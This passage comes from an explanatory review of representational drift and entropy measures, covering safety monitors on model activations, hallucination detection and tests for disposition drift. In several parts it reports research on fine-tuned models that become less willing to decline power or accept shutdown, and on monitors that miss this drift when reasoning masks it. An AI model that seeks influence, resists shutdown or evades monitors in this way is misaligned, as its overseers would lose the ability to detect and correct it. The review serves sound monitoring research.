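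A refitted decoder is unaffected by more changes than either of these. A linear decoder trained on the new vectors can undo any reversible linear change if it has enough data and its training doesn't penalise large weights too heavily. It is also the only one of the three that requires labels, and the only one that measures information about the state.

| | Rotation or reordering | Uniform change of scale | Stretching in one direction | Loss of a faint but useful direction |
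|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance after Procrustes alignment | No effect | Rises | Rises | Rises slightly |
| CKA | No effect | No effect | Falls | Hardly changes |
| Log loss of a refitted linear decoder | No effect | No effect | No effect | Rises |
| Log loss of the frozen decoder | Usually rises | Usually rises | Usually rises | Rises |

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) avoids alignment by describing each vector relative to the vectors of a fixed set of anchor inputs. If these new coordinates are cosine similarities, for example, rotating the whole space doesn't change them.

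### Lost information and moved information

Comparing a frozen decoder with a refitted one separates information that has been lost from information that has only moved. This test is easier to run after an update than after a change in the world, because the hospital can run its stored X-rays from release, which have confirmed diagnoses, through both versions of the model. The patients, images and labels are the same, so any difference must come from the model. The test doesn't require new labels, but it covers only the kinds of patients in the stored set.

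In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) ran this kind of test on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The decoders were safety monitors, which read a model's internal vector for a prompt and flag, for example, a harmful request or personal information. Duan trained the monitors on the original models, then scored them, unchanged, on the same held-out prompts after each update. Some updates quantised the model, storing its weights with fewer bits. Others fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights alone, or with QLoRA, which does the same on a quantised model.

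| Update | Median change in AUROC | Tests with a fall of 0.05 or more | Tests with a final AUROC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit or 4-bit quantisation | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantisation | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation adjusted to typical activations | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

In 42 of the cases Duan also trained new decoders on the updated vectors. These recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so nearly all of the information was still in the vectors but had moved. Most repairs did not need labels. Duan ran unlabelled prompts through both versions of the model, fitted a map from the new vectors to the old ones and applied the frozen decoder to the mapped vectors. For the monitor of personal information, AUROC had fallen by 0.13 to 0.15 from 0.855, and the map restored it to between 0.853 and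 0.861. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts made performance much worse, so the recovery depended on pairing the prompts correctly.

Duan reports that the map repaired all 111 monitors that needed it, but a repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the loss or brought AUROC back above 0.70. The percentages in the table are also less precise than they would be with 2,520 independent tests, because the tests reuse the same prompts and cover only two models and four monitoring tasks.

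Losses depended heavily on the monitor's task. The monitor for personal information lost 0.05 or more in 57% of tests, compared with 8% for the monitor that separates dangerous requests from harmless ones with similar wording. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates had taught the models to handle personal information differently, which may explain part of the gap. But fine-tuning on refusals did little harm to the second monitor, so retraining a behaviour doesn't necessarily disable the monitor for it.

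The second task used XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that pairs safe questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?" with dangerous requests that use the same words. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) used the same prompts to study much larger updates. Each distilled model in the study was a base model that its developer had trained further on about 800,000 examples curated with a stronger model. Tsatsos measured how far this training had rotated the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one.

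| Base model | AUROC of the decoder on the base model | Same decoder on the distilled model | Refitted decoder on the distilled model | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 35° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 31° |

The frozen decoder lost little of its ability to separate the classes after a rotation of 35°. Its score is a weighted sum of the vector's numbers, so it doesn't change when vectors move at right angles to the weights. If the classes were two round clouds and rotation were the only cause of lost separation, the decoder would keep a fraction cos θ of its original separation, or 82 to 86% for these angles, but it kept 88 to 98%. Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with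 "How", and most of them rotated by similar amounts. The angle between two versions is therefore a poor predictor of whether a decoder still works.

The two studies mostly agree, because the distinction that survived distillation was also the most stable one in Duan's tests. Tsatsos's results provide no evidence about a monitor of personal information.

AUROC also misses part of the damage. A second test set mixed toxic prompts with harmless ones that sound dangerous. The decoders wrongly flagged 29 to 42% of the harmless prompts with the base models and 38 to 68% with the distilled ones, yet AUROC on the whole set changed by no more than 0.042. The decoders still ranked the prompts about as well, but the scores had shifted relative to the threshold. Log loss would register this shift as decoder mismatch. Neither study reports log loss or any other entropy, so there are no figures in bits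 for how much information these updates moved or destroyed.

### A safety classifier under simulated drift

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, reached a much more alarming conclusion. They trained a logistic regression classifier to recognise toxic comments from a language model's embeddings, using 10,000 comments, half of them toxic. They then altered the embeddings of the test comments artificially instead of updating the model. Each embedding had a length of 1, and they restored that length after one of three changes:

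- adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the vector
- adding the same vector, of length σ, to every embedding
- mixing each embedding with a randomly rotated copy of itself, more strongly for larger σ

Without drift, the classifier's AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.90. It fell by less than 5% when σ was below 0.01, but at σ = 0.028 it was 0.4975, no better than guessing. Larger values of σ made little difference.

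The classifier's confidence hardly reflected the failure. Its mean confidence fell from 0.85 to 0.73, although a classifier guessing between two equally common classes should have a confidence of 0.5. It made 72% of its mistakes with confidence above 0.8, and at 90% confidence it was right 56% of the time. An operator who watched mean confidence or predictive entropy would have seen a modest change and might have ignored it.

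Sahoo and colleagues describe a σ of 0.02 as a drift of about 1°. That is correct for the fixed vector, which has a total length of 0.02. Gaussian noise, however, adds an error of about 0.02 to each of 896 numbers, so its total length is

0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6

and it turns an embedding of length 1 by about 31°. A typical number in such an embedding is only about 0.033, so the noise is more than half as large as the signal. The collapse under Gaussian noise is much less surprising at that size.

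The AUROC near 0.5 for the fixed vector is harder to understand, because it doesn't follow from the published formula. Adding the same vector to every embedding shifts every score of a linear classifier by the same amount, so toxic comments should still rank above harmless ones. Rescaling each embedding to its original length changes the ranking only slightly.

Of the three changes, independent noise destroys some information, while the fixed vector and the mixing are almost entirely reversible at the strengths in the experiment. After either of those two changes, a refitted classifier should have recovered most of its performance. Sahoo and colleagues call the failure irreversible but report no results for a refitted classifier.

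Real updates seem to behave differently from Gaussian noise. The noise was meant to represent training noise and quantisation errors, but none of the 840 tests of real quantisation in Duan's study ended with an AUROC below 0.70. Tsatsos found that distillation turned the vectors of individual prompts by between 16° and 38° on average, about as far as the noise did, but the frozen decoders kept working. Fine-tuning moves the vectors of similar prompts in similar ways, whereas independent noise scatters them. Tsatsos excluded models trained by reinforcement learning alone because their vectors had turned by only about 1°.

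Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not reflect how real updates move embeddings, and say the size of real drift is unknown. They also report that toxic and harmless comments were less separable in an instruction-tuned model than in a base model, and attribute this to alignment training. But the base model had 0.6 billion parameters and the instruction-tuned model had 4 billion, so the difference could have come from size. The drift experiment is good evidence that a frozen classifier can fail while remaining confident, but weak evidence about how often an update will make one fail.

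### Brains that drift without forgetting

In brains, neural codes can change while performance stays the same. In *Dynamic Reorganization of Neuronal Activity Patterns in Parietal Cortex*, Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017) followed the same neurons in mice for a month while the mice performed a navigation task they had already learned. Individual neurons changed their activity over weeks, but information about the task could still be read from the whole population for more than a week. Of the neurons strongly tuned to a location in the maze, 60% changed their tuning within two weeks and 80% within 30 days.

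Rule and colleagues also examined the direction of the changes in these recordings. A fixed decoder would work indefinitely if drift were confined to directions it ignores. Most of the drift resembled the ordinary variation within a single day, which has little effect on the decoded position. But the drift overlapped more than chance would explain with the directions that carry the animal's position and movement, so a fixed decoder slowly failed. For three of the four mice, a simulation matched the data when drift was limited to between 14 and 26 dimensions, around a fifth of the total. A simple rule that adjusted a decoder's weights after each error could track the changing neural code over 12 days, provided it received the animal's true position as feedback.

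van der Veldt and colleagues add a condition to the definition of drift given at the start. The changes must accumulate and not revert. A neuron's response also varies with attention, excitability and chance, and such variation can look like drift if a researcher compares only two days. Suppose a number in a code starts at 0 and receives a random change with a variance of 1 every week. If the changes accumulate, its variance after 100 weeks is 100. If the number also loses half of its offset each week, the variance levels off at 1.33. Only a series of measurements can distinguish the two, and the same is true of a model that a developer updates every month.

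Drift is not universal. According to van der Veldt and colleagues, it is slow in brain areas close to the senses and muscles and fastest in the hippocampus, which is important for new memories. Bats on fixed flight routes have exceptionally stable codes for position. *Differential stability of task variable representations in retrosplenial cortex* notes that codes for odours in the piriform cortex drift from day to day unless the animal smells them often. In the mouse hippocampus, however, more frequent visits to the same environment made drift faster.

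*Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* cites earlier work showing that drift within single brain regions is consistent with a rotation of the neural population's code that preserves the distances between states. Procrustes alignment removes this kind of change. The comparison with software is limited because later stages of a brain may adjust to the changing code. The output layer of a retrained classifier also adjusts, but a separate safety monitor or search index that reads the same vectors does not.

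### Models that keep learning

Some systems learn continually from a stream of tasks. With ordinary training, each new task tends to ruin performance on the earlier ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The damage may be partly in the output layer and partly in the representation, and refitting the output layer separates the two here too. Suppose a model's accuracy on chest X-rays falls from 95% to 60% after it learns to read mammograms. A developer then freezes the encoder, trains a new output layer on the old chest X-rays and gets 90%. The new layer recovered 30 of the 35 lost points, so that part of the loss was in the old output layer. The other 5 points reflect information that the new layer couldn't recover from the representation.

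Van der Veldt and colleagues explain that methods for preventing forgetting differ in how much drift they allow. Some keep the old codes stable by freezing the part of the network that learned an old task, or by penalising changes to weights that matter for it. Others restrict updates to directions that don't affect old tasks. Replay mixes old examples into the new training data, so that later layers can follow changes in earlier ones. The last two approaches can preserve performance while the codes drift, but van der Veldt and colleagues see no benefit in the drift itself. Evidence on whether new tasks speed up drift is mixed. They cite one study in which additional tasks accelerated it in artificial networks and another in which new environments slowed it in mice.

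A network can also lose the ability to learn. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to distinguish two kinds of object in photographs. The tasks didn't become harder. On early tasks the networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse. The test didn't measure performance on old tasks, so this loss is separate from forgetting.

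In a second experiment, a network learned 100 image classes, five at a time. At the end it was 5% less accurate than a network trained from scratch on all of them. Many of its neurons had become almost inactive, and its stable rank had fallen. Stable rank, like effective rank, measures roughly how many independent directions the vectors use. The same pattern appeared in a simulated walking robot even though its surroundings never changed. The robot improved for about 3 million steps, then got worse, and after 20 million steps it failed every time. By the end, most of its network's neurons were dormant and the network's stable rank had dropped markedly.

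Techniques that keep the weights small reduced the problem. The best remedy was to reset a tiny share of little-used neurons to random values at every step, which kept the networks able to learn. Several popular techniques, including dropout, made the problem worse. In their later review, van der Veldt and colleagues note that resetting neurons doesn't prevent forgetting. They expect that combining resetting with replay could produce stable performance and drifting representations, much as in brains, but they haven't tested this.

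A falling effective rank could warn the developer of a continually trained model that the model will soon learn poorly. A frozen model no longer learns, so it cannot lose plasticity after release. Effective rank is less informative about how well the current codes match the world. For example, an encoder that places healthy patients at one point and sick patients at another has an effective rank of only 1, yet its state ambiguity is zero.

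### Reading the history of a data stream from weights

When a developer retrains a model regularly, the weights of the successive versions may record how the data changed. Guan (2026) tested this in *Latent States in Neural Networks* on two streams of labelled data: Reddit posts in six categories of true or misleading content, divided into 35 windows of 60 days, and Yelp reviews with one to five stars, divided into 56 windows of 90 days. For each window, Guan trained ten small classifiers from different random starts. The classifiers used features from frozen encoders, so only the classifiers' weights could record changes in the data.

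The neurons were in a different order in each of the ten classifiers, so a program first matched them up. Guan then reduced each set of weights to three numbers, averaged these within each window and fitted a hidden Markov model to the sequence. The Markov model could stay in its current state or move to the next, but not go back. It divided the Reddit data into 11 periods and the Yelp data into 15.

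If these periods are meaningful, a classifier should do better on other windows from its own period than on windows from different periods. The scores below are differences in macro-F1, corrected for the difficulty of each test window.

| | Reddit | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage within a period | 0.109 | 0.018 |
| Advantage when comparing windows equally far apart in time | 0.027 | 0.006 |
| Advantage with periods of equal length instead | 0.104 | 0.017 |

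Most of the advantage arises because windows in the same period are close together in time. Cutting the timeline into equal pieces works almost as well as the hidden Markov model. Guan attributes this to a few large shifts that dominate each stream, which any division into consecutive blocks is likely to catch.

The periods also reflect the mix of classes. On Reddit, the difference in class frequencies between two periods had a rank correlation of −0.88 with how well classifiers transferred between them, while the distance between the classifiers' weights had a correlation of only −0.62. On Yelp, the correlations were −0.41 and −0.29. After adjusting for class frequencies and time, Guan still found an advantage of 0.038 for transfer within periods on Reddit. The same regression gave −0.0003 on Yelp. Guan counts this as weak evidence for an effect because shuffled data gave even lower values.

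The three numbers capture only about 11% of the variation in the weights, so other changes could have gone unnoticed. Forbidding returns to earlier states also works poorly for seasonal data, because each winter would have to count as a new period. The method also requires labels for every window, because each classifier is trained on them. An operator who has those labels can measure the mix of classes directly or, as in Shikhman's retraining trigger, score a frozen decoder.

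## What can be measured in a deployed language model?

A hospital that runs its own copy of a model knows when the model changes, but a company that uses a language model through a provider's interface may not. The company usually can't read the model's internal vectors either. Language models also lack an obvious environment state, S. A mammogram classifier is built to find cancer, but users can ask a language model about anything, so someone has to define S before a conditional entropy can be calculated.

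### Three levels of access

An operator who has the weights can run the model on any text and record its activations. If there are true states to compare the activations with, the operator can compute all the measures described so far. A language model computes a vector at every layer for each token (a word or part of a word), so the operator has to choose which vectors to track and keep to that choice.

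Some interfaces return no vectors but return the probabilities the model gave to each possible next token, or to the few most likely ones. An operator can calculate the entropy of these probabilities without knowing the right answer. An operator who knows the right answer can also calculate the log loss, which is the frozen-decoder loss with the model's own output layer as the decoder.

Other interfaces return only text. The operator can still ask the same question many times and count the answers.

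| Access | Possible without true answers | Possible with true answers |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and activations | Entropy of the vectors, relative entropy between old and new vectors | State ambiguity, within-state dispersion, mutual information |
| Token probabilities | Entropy of the next token | Log loss of the model's answers |
| Text only | Entropy of repeated answers | Error rate, state ambiguity given the answer |

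The model computes its answers from its vectors, so the answers can't carry more information about S than all the vectors together do. A state ambiguity calculated from answers is therefore an upper limit on the ambiguity of the vectors, apart from sampling error. The gap between the two can be large if the vectors contain information about S that doesn't appear in the answers.

### Choosing the state

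A language model may get a question about tax law and then one about a football match, and no single fact determines both answers. An operator can define S only by choosing a set of questions whose answers somebody can check.

The measurement needs a set of questions across which S varies. A single question, such as "What is the capital of France?", has only one answer, so H(S) is zero and the model's vectors can't reduce it. If every question in the set has four possible answers in random order, S can be the position of the correct one, and H(S) is 2 bits whatever the subject.

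The answers also need dates. Suppose that for each of several hundred local offices, an operator asks the model which of two politicians holds it, with the names in random order. The model gives one name a probability of 95% every time, and at release that name is correct for 95% of the offices. Over the next two years, a fifth of the offices pass to the other politician, regardless of whether the model was right about them. The model's weights stay the same and it can't search the web, so it keeps giving the same answers with the same probabilities.

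| | At release | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the model's answers (bits) | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 77% |
| State ambiguity given the preferred answer (bits) | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Log loss (bits) | 0.29 | 1.05 |

The loss is now 1.05 bits, slightly worse than the 1 bit a model would get by always giving each name 50%. Decoder mismatch accounts for 0.27 bits of this, because the model is still 95% confident in answers that are right 77% of the time. But an operator who marked the answers against the answer key from release would see no change in any of the four rows.

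The result depends on the questions. A set of chemistry questions would show no drift here. It helps to include some questions whose answers never change, such as arithmetic. If the model does worse on those, the model or its settings have probably changed. If accuracy falls only on the dated questions and the model's replies are the same as before, the world has changed.

### Token entropy and semantic entropy

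Most research on entropy in language models is about finding individual answers that are likely to be wrong, not measuring drift. The simplest measure is token entropy, the predictive entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which an operator can average over the answer. Token entropy can be high because the wording is uncertain, even when the fact is not. For example, if four of ten replies are "Paris", three are "It's Paris" and three are "The capital is Paris", their entropy is 1.57 bits when each wording counts as a different answer, although all ten mean the same thing.

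*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) proposed a measure that ignores wording. A program samples several answers to a question, ten in most of the paper's tests. A second language model then compares pairs of answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. The probability of each meaning is the sum of the probabilities of the answers in its group, and semantic entropy is the entropy of the meanings' probabilities.

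The semantic entropy of the ten replies about Paris is zero. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model answered a question about the target of a cancer drug sometimes with the correct protein variant and sometimes with a similar one. If it gave each half the time, the semantic entropy would be 1 bit. An operator who sees only text can estimate the probability of each meaning as the share of answers with that meaning. Farquhar and colleagues used this version for GPT-4, which did not return token probabilities at the time, and found that on other models it worked about as well as the full version, which uses those probabilities.

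Grouping answers by meaning can produce errors. In one case, a model gave the launch date of a television service as 1998 in one answer and as 1 October 1998 in others. The program treated these as different meanings, which made the entropy misleadingly high.

Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for detecting wrong answers, where 0.5 is no better than chance. An entropy that counts every wording separately had an average of 0.691. The models were early versions of Llama, Falcon and Mistral, and newer results are weaker. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on eight sets of questions. With GPT-4o-mini, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.65.

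Villani and colleagues propose a score that needs token probabilities but only one answer. They collect the token entropies of many answers into a reference distribution. For a new answer, they calculate the share of reference values below its average token entropy and the share below its highest token entropy. The score is the square root of the product of the two shares. For example, if the shares are 60% and 99%, the score is 0.77.

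On GPT-4o-mini, this score had an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.74. A simpler score that uses only an average had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.75, so the extra detail added little. Over all 80 combinations of model and question set, the new score and semantic entropy did not differ significantly in average rank. Villani and colleagues built the reference distribution from the same answers they scored, so there was no held-out test. They also relied on a small language model to decide which answers were wrong, so the labels are only proxies for correctness. The newest model in the study was GPT-4.1, and the results may not carry over to current models.

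Both measures describe how much a model's answers vary, not whether they are true. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method targets wrong answers that are arbitrary, meaning they change with the random seed, and that it doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong. Villani and colleagues note that no test of token entropies can work if right and wrong answers have the same entropies, as may happen when a model has learned from incorrect data. The outdated answers about local offices present the same problem. The model hasn't changed, so its token entropy and semantic entropy can't have changed either. Semantic entropy also stays the same when an update swaps the shares of a right and a wrong answer, as with the swapped stickers at the parcel depot.

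Semantic entropy is imprecise for a single question too. If a model gives its second choice 5% of the time, the true entropy is 0.29 bits, but all ten samples will agree in 60% of cases, giving an estimate of zero. An operator can reduce this error by averaging over many questions. Neither study followed a model over time, so neither shows how stable such an average would be.

### Consistent, or correct?

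The difference between variation and error is also the subject of a dispute about how advanced AI systems will fail. In research that began in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving inconsistently. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

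error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

For multiple-choice questions, the main version of this split uses relative entropy. Let y be the true answer, f the probabilities from one run and f̄ their average over all runs, which the researchers calculate from the logarithms of the probabilities. Then

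average log loss = D(y ‖ f̄) + average of D(f̄ ‖ f)

where the first term is the bias and the second is the variance. Suppose a question has two possible answers. In half of the runs the model gives the correct one 90%, and in the other half it gives it 10%. The average is 50%, so the bias is 1 bit. The variance is 0.74 bits, and the error-incoherence is 0.74 / 1.74, or 42%. If the model instead gives the correct answer 10% in every run, the loss is 3.32 bits, but all of it is bias and the error-incoherence is zero.

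Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and safety questions. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Even on the same question, runs with more reasoning than the median were much less consistent than the others, although their accuracy was similar. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and, less clearly, less consistent ones on the hardest. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures on complex tasks will tend to look like industrial accidents rather than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

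They also found that averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but didn't affect the bias. So averaging would not correct an outdated fact, because every run contains the same mistake.

Kinne (2026) objects in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, an opinion article for Tech Policy Press, that the study overlooks a third kind of failure, which Kinne calls epistemic drift. A model with this failure stays consistent and passes its usual tests while its outputs gradually move away from the truth. Organisations that check only for consistency would not notice. Kinne argues that splitting error into bias and variance can't detect this drift, and that regulators should not base rules on that split.

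The criticism is partly right. Variance is calculated without an answer key, so like semantic entropy it misses errors the model makes consistently. Bias calculated from an old key would also stay the same when the correct answers changed. But with a current key, bias does measure consistent departures from the correct answers. If the list of office holders were updated, the model's new mistakes would appear as bias, and error-incoherence would fall. The method has no way to supply those current answers.

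Hägele and colleagues acknowledged this limit before Kinne wrote. They explain in their summary that measuring bias and variance rigorously requires well-defined targets, such as multiple-choice answers or software tests, so they can conclude less about open-ended goals. For safety questions without fixed options, they could measure only how much the answers varied. They also tested each model at only one point in time, so their results provide no evidence about drift in either direction.

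Kinne's evidence for epistemic drift is thin. Kinne cites a study of almost 1,000 AI medical devices cleared by US regulators, in which 43% of recalls came within a year of authorisation. A device that fails so soon may never have worked well enough, which is a different problem from drift. Kinne also has a commercial interest as the founder of VeracIQ, which the article's biographical note describes as a patent-pending, information-theoretic method for detecting epistemic drift. The article contains no test results for it. A buyer should ask for a test on models whose drift has already been measured against dated answers, with a count of false alarms.

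### The entropy of behaviour

Fadli (2025), in *Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models*, applies entropy to a model's conduct instead of its knowledge. The paper starts from the claim that AI systems drift away from human goals unless developers keep correcting them, by analogy with the second law of thermodynamics. A classifier, trained on 1,500 responses labelled by hand, sorts each response into one of five classes:

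- helpful and aligned with the user's intent and ethical constraints
- helpful but misaligned
- a justified refusal
- an unjustified refusal
- off-topic or irrelevant

For each of 100 prompts, Fadli sampled 100 responses and calculated the entropy of the five class frequencies, which Fadli calls ethical entropy. Its maximum is ln 5, or 1.61 nats.

Fadli compared a less aligned and a more aligned version of each of four models: Llama 3, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5. Fadli used older or less safety-tuned releases of Claude and Gemini because no base versions were available. The less aligned versions ended with an average entropy of 0.70 nats and the more aligned ones with 0.12. In a simulated conversation, entropy rose from 0.32 to 0.68 nats over 500 interactions with the less aligned version and stayed at 0.12 with the more aligned one.

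Ethical entropy has the same weakness as semantic entropy. A model that always gives a harmful answer gets zero, the best possible score. A model that answers a borderline request helpfully and safely half the time, and justifiably refuses the other half, gets 0.69 nats, although both responses are acceptable.

The reported rates of drift are also inconsistent. Fadli gives a rate of 0.013 nats per step for the less aligned models, which would add up to 13 nats over the 1,000 simulated steps, eight times the maximum. At that rate, the rise in the simulated conversation would have taken 28 interactions instead of 500. The methods section doesn't describe what changed in the models between steps, and a model with fixed weights wouldn't be expected to drift while it answers unrelated prompts. Fadli also assumed that the base models produced entropy at a constant rate.

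Fadli proposes that regulators require an ethical entropy of at most 0.2 nats and "alignment work" of at least 0.01 nats per step. These limits don't follow from the experiments. With two classes of response, an entropy of 0.2 nats corresponds to a split of about 95% to 5%, so a model whose responses are 95% helpful meets the limit, but so does one whose responses are 95% harmful. Alignment work is the drift rate of the less aligned version minus that of the more aligned one, so a perfectly stable model would fail the second requirement if the less aligned version were stable too.

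The paper's alarm would not work as described either. It goes off when entropy changes by more than 0.001 nats from one prompt to the next, based on 50 responses to each. If all 50 responses to one prompt are in the same class and one of the 50 responses to the next is in a different class, entropy rises by 0.098 nats, almost 100 times the limit, so the alarm would go off constantly. Applying the same limit to the long-term average would not have detected the rise in the simulated conversation, which averaged only 0.0007 nats per interaction.

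### A test with a known error

Counting how often a model behaves well doesn't reward it for being consistently harmful. Kaplan (2026) uses this kind of count in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* and also measures how large a change the test can detect. A disposition here is a stable tendency, such as refusing dangerous requests.

Kaplan wrote 30 questions about self-interest, which test whether a model declines resources or influence its task doesn't require, and 30 about whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each question has six wordings. A third set contains 35 harmful requests from a public benchmark. Another language model classifies every reply as aligned or not. The designer's judgement about good conduct determines the correct answer, so S in this test is a norm rather than a fact about the world.

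Each version of a model answered every question twice, so any difference between its two sets of answers is noise. On the self-interest questions, the two sets typically differed by about 3 percentage points. Most of the noise came from the models' randomness and little from the classifier, so adding questions would improve precision more than using a better classifier would.

Kaplan then caused drift on purpose by fine-tuning two models on 6,000 medical questions and varying the share of answers that were subtly harmful. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason in writing before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which doesn't have a separate reasoning phase. Kaplan always compared each model with the same model fine-tuned only on correct answers, because fine-tuning on harmless data can change behaviour too.

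On the self-interest questions, the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, where almost all answers were aligned. It was 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama. For harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. Halving any of these figures would take four times as many questions.

The next table shows how much Qwen's share of aligned answers about self-interest changed, in percentage points. The last row shows how far the model's internal vectors shifted along a direction associated with power-seeking, as a percentage of the shift when all the training answers were harmful.

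| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Internal reading | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |

A model trained on 75% harmful answers looked the same as one trained on correct answers when reasoning was on. With reasoning off, the same weights produced 30 points fewer aligned answers, and the vectors had also moved most of the way. In a separate experiment, Kaplan limited the number of reasoning tokens the model could write before answering.

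| Tokens of reasoning | 0 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change with 75% harmful answers | −20.9 | −4.7 | −1.7 | −4.4 |
| Change with 100% harmful answers | −39.8 | −20.4 | −15.6 | −16.9 |

At 75%, 256 tokens of reasoning hid almost four-fifths of the drift, and at 100% they hid about half. The model does not seem to have been disguising bad intentions, since fewer than 2% of replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also let the original safety training take effect. Part of the effect is due to a ceiling. Reasoning also raised the share of aligned answers in the model trained on correct advice, from 84% to 97%, which left less room for differences to show.

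An evaluator who sees only text can detect much of the hidden drift by testing the model with reasoning switched off, if the provider allows it. The internal measurement gave an earlier signal but was less specific. Fine-tuning on correct advice shifted it without making behaviour worse, and that shift was about twice as large as the further shift caused by adding harmful content.

Kaplan reports shares rather than entropies. Shares work better here because entropy can be the same whether most answers are aligned or most are misaligned. With reasoning off, 88% of answers about self-interest were aligned after training on correct advice and 45% after training on harmful advice. The entropy of aligned versus misaligned answers rose from 0.54 to 0.99 bits. If the aligned share had fallen further, to 12%, the entropy would have returned to 0.54 bits, wrongly suggesting that the model had recovered.

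Averaging over different dispositions can also hide drift. In a preliminary run with seven dispositions, the overall share of aligned answers fell by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while the share for self-interest fell by about 18 points. The same could happen if scores for politics and chemistry questions were averaged together. The study covers only two small models and drift that Kaplan induced deliberately, and it did not test a provider's updates.

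### Silent changes behind an interface

A provider can change a model without changing its name. Kaplan reviews several attempts to detect this from outside. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large differences on several tasks. They also asked the same version twice and got different answers 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. According to Kaplan, none of these studies reports how small a change it could have detected.

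Such a test starts from the model's self-disagreement rate. If that rate is 7%, the model will answer about 35 of 500 questions differently on a second attempt, and usually between 24 and 46. Only a count above 46 suggests that the provider has changed something, and not necessarily the model. When Kaplan ran identical weights on different server instances, the share of aligned answers varied by up to about 3 percentage points.

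Relative entropy detects some changes in the answers that semantic entropy misses. If an update reverses a 90% to 10% split between two answers with different meanings, semantic entropy stays the same, but the relative entropy between the new answers and the old ones is 2.54 bits. Like other measures that don't use labels, relative entropy can't show whether the model got better or worse.

The amount of text needed depends on the size of the change. Suppose a model gives its second-choice answer to a question 5% of the time before an update and 20% afterwards. With text alone, an operator would need about 70 answers from each date for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With token probabilities, the operator could detect it from a single query at each date, provided the answer is one token long and the provider's hardware adds little variation. Rare behaviour is much harder to track.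 Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a 0.4% rate of misaligned replies from 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version. Replies to the same question are not independent, so a real test would need more.

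## How would an alarm be calibrated?

The frozen-decoder loss of a healthy model varies from month to month because each month's labels come from different cases. An operator needs a threshold that this variation rarely crosses but real drift usually does. The right threshold depends mostly on how many labels the operator can collect and how often somebody checks the result.

### A monitor for a frozen classifier

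Suppose an operator runs a frozen classifier and can pay for some true labels every month. At release, the operator fixes everything that could later change the score by itself: the layer to read, the numbers that normalise its vectors, and the decoder, which should be the model's own output layer.

1. Log the vector for every input, with the date and the device.
2. Pick cases at random, without looking at their codes, and find out their true states.
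3. Calculate the average log loss of the frozen decoder on these cases.
4. Refit the decoder on four-fifths of these cases at a time, and calculate its average loss on the rest.
5. Report both averages with 95% intervals, overall and for each state.

The random choice in step 2 avoids the biases of labels that arrive by other routes. The breakdown in step 5 can show where a fault lies. Take the parcel depot after it starts to put west stickers on eastbound parcels, and suppose it audits 400 parcels, about 100 for each region. On average, its report would look like this, in bits:

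| | All parcels | North | South | West | East |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder at release | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Frozen decoder now | 1.66 ± 0.22 | 0.63 ± 0.28 | 0.63 ± 0.28 | 0.63 ± 0.28 | 4.75 ± 0.17 |
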